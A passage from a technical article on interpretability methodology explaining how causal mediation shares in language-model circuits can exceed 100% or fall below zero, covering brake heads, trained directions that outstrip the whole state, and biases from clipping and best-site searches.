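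The last row is about a quarter of the total. Among the poorer women, those with advanced cancer were much less likely to have major surgery, and this link was weaker among the affluent women. Survival would rise by an estimated 0.7 points if doctors and patients in poorer areas made the same treatment decisions as those in affluent areas did for the same age and stage. Vansteelandt and Daniel present the analysis mainly as an illustration, with several simplifications.

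Much of this method is unnecessary for a language model, because a researcher can run both prompts and insert any combination of the stored values. She also knows the order of the layers, and therefore which features could have influenced which others.

Even with full control, the effect can be divided in more than one way. The formulas of Vansteelandt and Daniel measure the effect through the first mediator with the second at its reference level, but the effect through the second with the first at its active level. If either A or B alone is enough to produce the whole effect, the one listed first gets 100% and the other gets 0%. Shapley values avoid this dependence by averaging over both orders.

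The dependence term doesn't measure this kind of redundancy either. It measures whether the features vary together within each group of prompts, and whether that affects the output. If A and B are 1 on every clean prompt and 0 on every counterfactual prompt, they don't vary within either group, so the term is zero.

Suppose features A and B are each active on half of the clean prompts and half of the counterfactual prompts, always together on the clean ones and never together on the counterfactual ones. If the output is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise, it averages 0.5 on clean prompts and 0 on counterfactual ones. Because each feature is equally common in both groups, the method attributes the whole difference to the dependence between them. To test whether this dependence affects a model's output, a researcher can insert A's value from one clean prompt and B's value from another,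 then compare the average output with that of runs in which both values come from the same clean prompt.

### Cost and choice of method

The cost of dividing an effect depends mostly on how many combinations of features the researcher tests. For 20 features and one prompt pair:

| Method | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint removal and restoration | 4 | two shares for the whole set |
| Single features and pairs | 211 | single effects and pair interactions |
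| 50 random orders | about 1,000 | approximate Shapley values |
| All subsets | 1,048,576 | exact Shapley values and all interactions |

At the speed of the ten-head experiment, testing all subsets of 20 heads would take about 15 days on the same CPU, and testing all subsets of 26 heads would take more than two and a half years.

Sampling random orders is the usual compromise, but 50 orders may not be enough. If a feature gets 0% of the credit in half of the orders and 100% in the other half, the standard error after 50 orders is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500 orders, or about 50,000 runs. Sampling is riskier for the minimum than for the average, because a missed context can only make the minimum too high, while the sampled average in this example is equally likely to be too high or too low.

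Testing only pairs takes less compute but can give very inaccurate shares if larger groups interact. In the earlier example, where the output needs any two of three features, dividing only the pair interactions would give each feature 100% of the effect instead of 33%.

Which method to use depends on the question:

| Question | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| How much of the behaviour does this set carry? | joint removal and restoration shares |
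| Can I delete this feature and keep the rest? | its removal share |
| Can I delete all of these features? | their joint removal share |
| How much credit should each feature get if the numbers must sum to the joint effect? | Shapley values, divided between groups first if the dictionary contains copies |
| Do two features replace or need each other? | their interaction as a separate term, in more than one context |
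| Does it matter that two features vary together across prompts? | the dependence term |

A Shapley value is interpretable only if the paper also reports the features included in the division, any grouping of them, the state of the rest of the model and the number of orders sampled.

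## Shares above 100 per cent and below zero

Some measured shares fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. Armstrong's ten heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B carried 144% of the effect, and the negative name mover 10.7 in GPT-2 small has a negative share under both removal and restoration. Such values look like mistakes if we think of the total effect as a fixed amount divided among the features.

A mediation share is a ratio of two changes in the output. The denominator is the difference between the clean and counterfactual outputs, but the output of a patched run can fall outside the range between them. Suppose the output is 5A − 2B, and both features are 0 in the counterfactual run and 1 in the clean run. The total effect is 3, so A has a share of 5/3 = 167% and B has a share of −2/3 = −67%. Removal and restoration give the same values, and the two shares sum to 100%.

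A set's removal share is 100% minus the restoration share of the rest of the model, so if one is out of range, the other is too. A removal share above 100% means that restoring only the rest moves the output in the wrong direction. Likewise, a restoration share above 100% means that removing the rest from the clean run would strengthen the behaviour.

### The whole indirect-object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference falls when they replace groups of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with their values from prompts with unrelated names:

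| Heads at their counterfactual values | Drop in logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less damage than removing only the circuit. A few odd prompts can't explain this, because it happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If we take the effect of all 144 heads as the total, the shares are:

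| Set | Removal share | Restoration share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit | 4.75 / 3.68 = 129% | (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 61% |
| Other heads | 1.44 / 3.68 = 39% | (3.68 − 4.75) / 3.68 = −29% |

The other heads are useful while the circuit is intact, since removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been removed, they push the output towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

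The circuit's removal share is 68 percentage points higher than its restoration share, which is the opposite of what redundancy would produce. If the other heads could stand in for the circuit, its removal share would be the lower of the two, as it is for name mover 9.9 (8% for removal and 72% for restoration). Splitting the total into three parts gives 61% for the circuit alone, −29% for the other heads alone and 68% for the combination. The negative part is too large to treat as zero, so a paper should report the four outputs.

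A share can also change sign with context. Removing backup head 11.2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 if the name movers are already missing. The removal effect of the negative name mover 10.7 changes even more, from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 without the name movers. Calling a head harmful because its share is negative therefore describes the head only in the state of the model where the share was measured.

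### Brakes left out of a circuit

A circuit can also score above 100% because the researcher left out components that suppress the behaviour. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. For example, a prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. The output measure is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

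In Qwen3-4B-Base, about ninety "reader" heads find the examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, write against the most recent label. Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. If a margin of zero counts as 0% of the behaviour, the brakes have a removal share of nearly −200%.

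A larger margin doesn't make the model better at the task in every respect. The readers give more weight to recent examples, and without the brakes the model leans towards whichever label came last. The brakes reduce the average margin but make the answer depend less on the order of the examples.

To test whether the heads they identified were sufficient, Gao and Gao kept a set of heads and replaced the outputs of all others with values from another prompt that had the same two labels. They did this only at the last position, where the model gives its answer, and kept the late MLPs. The test therefore covers how the model looks up the labels but not how it stores them earlier in the prompt.

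The table shows the change in the margin relative to the intact model. The percentages count the run with no heads kept as 0% and the intact model as 100%:

| Heads kept | Labels like "foo" and "bar" | Rare words as labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 189 identified heads | +0.89 (229%) | +1.26 (233%) |
| 79 identified heads | −0.28 (59%) | −0.47 (51%) |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.65 (6%) | −0.98 (−3%) |
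| Random set, control for the 189 | −0.64 (7%) | −0.98 (−3%) |
| None | −0.69 (0%) | −0.95 (0%) |

Gao and Gao state that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. If we count from a margin of zero instead, their figures give 49% and 59%. With either baseline, the identified heads do far better than random ones.

The set of 189 adds 110 readers and brakes that Gao and Gao found in a later experiment, in which the labels were meaningful words. With only these 189 heads active, the margin is more than twice the intact model's. The heads left out of the set mostly act as brakes, so removing them raises the margin, and the result does not mean that the 189 do more than 100% of the model's work. On the table's scale, the removal share of the heads left out is −129% for the first kind of label (100% minus 229%).

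Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there does not reduce the margin. This definition of completeness is one-sided because it ignores increases in the margin. If the aim is to explain the model's actual margin, 229% is a worse score than 95%, since the circuit lacks the components that keep the margin down.

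A score of 59% can also hide brakes, which are heads that lower the margin. Replacing the heads outside the 79-head set lowered the margin when those heads were in layers 0–19 or 20–27, but raised it when they were in layers 28–35, by 0.09 nats for one kind of label and 0.17 for the other. The 59% is therefore the net effect of leaving out both readers, which raise the margin, and brakes.

The same protocol gave similar results in two other models. In SmolLM3-3B, the final set of heads raised the margin 0.87 and 1.01 nats above the intact model's. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increases were 0.03 and 0.75 nats. Random sets lowered the margin in both models.

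Poor replacement values can also produce out-of-range shares. When Gao and Gao replaced heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text, the margin in Qwen3-4B fell to about −0.8 whether they kept an early version of the circuit, a random set of heads or none. These averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' own outputs as averages over matching prompts were. A negative score in that test mostly reflects damage from the replacement, so the test needs random sets as a control.

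Shares just above 100% also appear with matched counterfactuals. In SmolLM3-3B, patching in the outputs of 20 readers from a prompt with one changed example moved the margin by 2.16 nats, while changing the whole prompt moved it by 2.05, so the readers' share is 105%. With the other kind of label, it is 117% (1.52 / 1.30).

### Directions trained to have a large effect

A share above 100% can come from how a researcher chose the direction to patch, as well as from brakes in the model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching the model's state along it produces the answer to the other prompt. Patching along this direction often has a larger effect than patching the entire state, even though the state contains the direction.

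Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of the state. Let Δ be the difference between the states in the two runs, *w* the gradient of the output and *d* a direction of length 1. The effects are:

- Whole state: *w* · Δ
- Direction *d*: (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

If we split the state into orthogonal directions, their effects sum to the effect of the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other directions have a negative combined effect.

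Suppose that Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). The two runs then differ only in the first coordinate, but the output depends on both:

| What is patched | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| Direction (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The direction (0.92, 0.38) has a share of 121% because patching along it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although that coordinate is the same in both runs. The orthogonal direction moves it back by the same amount. Its share of −21% comes entirely from this correction, so the model has no separate mechanism that opposes the behaviour.

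The best direction lies halfway between Δ and *w*. If θ is the angle between them, the largest effect a single direction can have is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. An angle of 45° gives the 121% in the example. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° at the last position after the last layer, and at that angle a single direction can reach about 330%. The formula assumes that the output depends on the same direction for all prompt pairs, which was nearly true in these tasks.

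A training objective that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such directions. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, rewards a higher probability for the other prompt's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last position after the last layer, where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. The trained direction's share was significantly above 100% in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median share was between 164% and 300%.

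They then started from the same random directions and changed only the objective, so that it penalised the squared difference between the direction's effect and the total effect. The resulting shares were typically within 3 percentage points of 100%, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

One objection is that the state could contain a real opposing feature that lowers the effect of the whole. In some of the agreement tasks, for example, the two prompts differ in both the noun and whether it is singular or plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that kept the noun the same and changed only whether it was singular or plural. The trained directions still had median shares of 120–214%, about the same as before, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the cause, but not every other feature that might accompany the plural.

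Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem either. On the indirect-object task with two names, the trained direction's share was still above 100% in all 13 models tested on new templates. A direction can generalise well and still have a larger effect than the state it belongs to.

Inflated shares are harder to notice in the middle of the network, where they are often below 100% and so look plausible. One of the film reviews reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained direction had a share of 86%, but patching the whole state at that position gave 9%, so most of the 86% is excess.

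Across six small models, patching the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The median excess at these sites was 14% of the total effect. Much of the excess depended on changes in attention, since holding later attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of patching whole states.

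At these sites, the squared-error objective also needs a different target. With the total effect as the target, the median excess across all the sites was still 9% of the total effect, close to the 11% for cross-entropy. Using the whole state's effect at the same site as the target removed most of the excess.

### The 109.8% sentiment direction

A well-known example comes from Tigges and colleagues (2024), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined. A single trained direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b when patched at every position of one layer. Patching the full layer gives exactly 100%, so the direction appeared to account for more of the behaviour than the full layer.

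Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code with three random starts and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's share is not reliably above 100%. The result is also not a clean example of the objective inflating a share, because the code trained the direction only at the adjective and then patched it everywhere.

Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment in six other models. In Pythia-410m, the score was 198.8%, and its interval includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of training runs. They acknowledge that they chose this correction after seeing some of the results, including the first run for Pythia-410m. Of the other five intervals, four include 100% and one lies below it.

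Patching a few positions can produce more than the total effect, even without a trained direction. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole state at the adjective and the verb gave 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. A mixture of two prompts can move the output further than either prompt alone. At such sites, the fair comparison for a trained direction is the whole state at the same positions, whose share may be well above or below 100%.

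### An earlier dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers were already arguing about such effects before 2025. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can combine two parts of the state, one that changes with the input but does not affect the output, and another that affects the output but does not change with the input. They called this an interpretability illusion, because patching the direction activates a pathway that is dormant on these prompts.

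In the two-dimensional example, this happens if *w* is (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). Patching the whole state then has no effect, because the runs differ only in the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. But patching the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes has an effect of ½.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern on the indirect-object task. Patching one direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. They regarded another direction, in the residual stream, as faithful to the model's computation. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, also more than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual vector.

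Wu and colleagues disputed the word "illusion". They argued that such effects can reveal real causal structure in the model, even if the prompts in question don't use it. The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation should cover. A dormant pathway is relevant to a claim about what an edit can make the model do. But a mediation share is supposed to measure how the model turns the difference between two particular prompts into a difference in output, so an effect that the full state does not produce shouldn't count towards it.

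### Comparing a trained direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Also measure what the site adds when patched together with one other region of the same layer, and choose the larger effect using the training prompts. This avoids underestimating a site that needs another one.
2. Divide the direction's effect by this reference effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the way the direction was chosen.
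3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect but the direction does, don't treat the direction's effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with later attention patterns held fixed. The check takes at most five patched runs per prompt pair. For the film review, it gives these results as percentages of the total effect:

| Site | Trained direction | Whole state, larger of the two measurements |
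| --- | --- | --- |
| "sweet", layer 2 | 31% | 50% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 53% | 54% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 86% | 10% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 5% | about 0% |
| Last position, after the last layer | 298% | 100% |

Without the comparison, "cherished" would look like a more important site than "sweet". The whole-state effects suggest the opposite.

Passing the check shows only that a direction's effect is no larger than the whole state's, not that the direction represents sentiment. The rule that the parts sum to the whole requires orthogonal directions, so it doesn't apply directly to sparse-autoencoder features, but patching the whole vector at the same site is still a useful reference for them.

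### Small denominators and clipped shares

A researcher should check the total effect before looking for brakes or inflated directions. A very small total effect can inflate the share, as it did for the third of the three prompt pairs in the earlier example. If measurement error turns a total effect of 0.1 into −0.1, the share changes sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore kept only cases in which the interval for the average total effect was above zero.

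Clipping replaces shares above 100% with 100% and negative shares with 0%. It is a poor alternative. In the same example, it lowers the mean of the three shares from 83% to 67%, which is still well above the ratio of means (52%) because the third pair still counts as much as each of the others.

Clipping can also create an effect where there is none. If half of the prompt pairs have a share of +20% and the other half −20%, the average is zero, but setting the negative shares to zero raises it to 10%.

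For the larger deviations in this section, clipping removes the most informative part of the result:

| Measurement | Share | After clipping | What the clipped value hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of the indirect-object circuit | 129% | 100% | the other heads favour the wrong name without it |
| Restoration of the other heads | −29% | 0% | the same opposition |
| The 189 heads for in-context learning | 229% | 100% | the heads left out act as brakes |
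| Trained direction for the film reviews | 298% | 100% | the direction exceeds the whole state |

Accuracy has a similar ceiling. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where a trained direction's share was above 100%, both the direction and the whole state gave the right answer on every test pair, so their accuracies were identical although their effects differed.

Reporting only the best site from a search adds another bias. Suppose a researcher patches 24 layers, none of which has a real effect, and the measured shares vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 24 will be about 19% on average. With a standard deviation of 50 points, which is possible for single prompt pairs, at least one layer will reach 100% in about 42% of searches.

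*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) tests whether a choice forced on a model affects its later behaviour through its internal state. The paper applies its mediation statistic only where the baseline effect exceeds a threshold, clips it to between 0 and 1, and searches for the best site. It reports mean maxima of 1.000 and describes the causal mediation as strong.

An average of values that can't exceed 1 rounds to 1.000 only if nearly all of them are at or very close to 1. The average would be the same whether the unclipped maxima were 100%, 150% or 300%. The threshold protects against the smallest denominators, and chance alone is unlikely to put almost every maximum at the limit. But if a search includes a site that determines the whole output, such as all positions of one layer, the maximum will be at least 100% whatever the model does.

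A more informative report would give the chosen site's unclipped share on the test prompts and the other sites' shares. If a plot needs a limited axis, the caption can give the number of values outside its range and the most extreme value.
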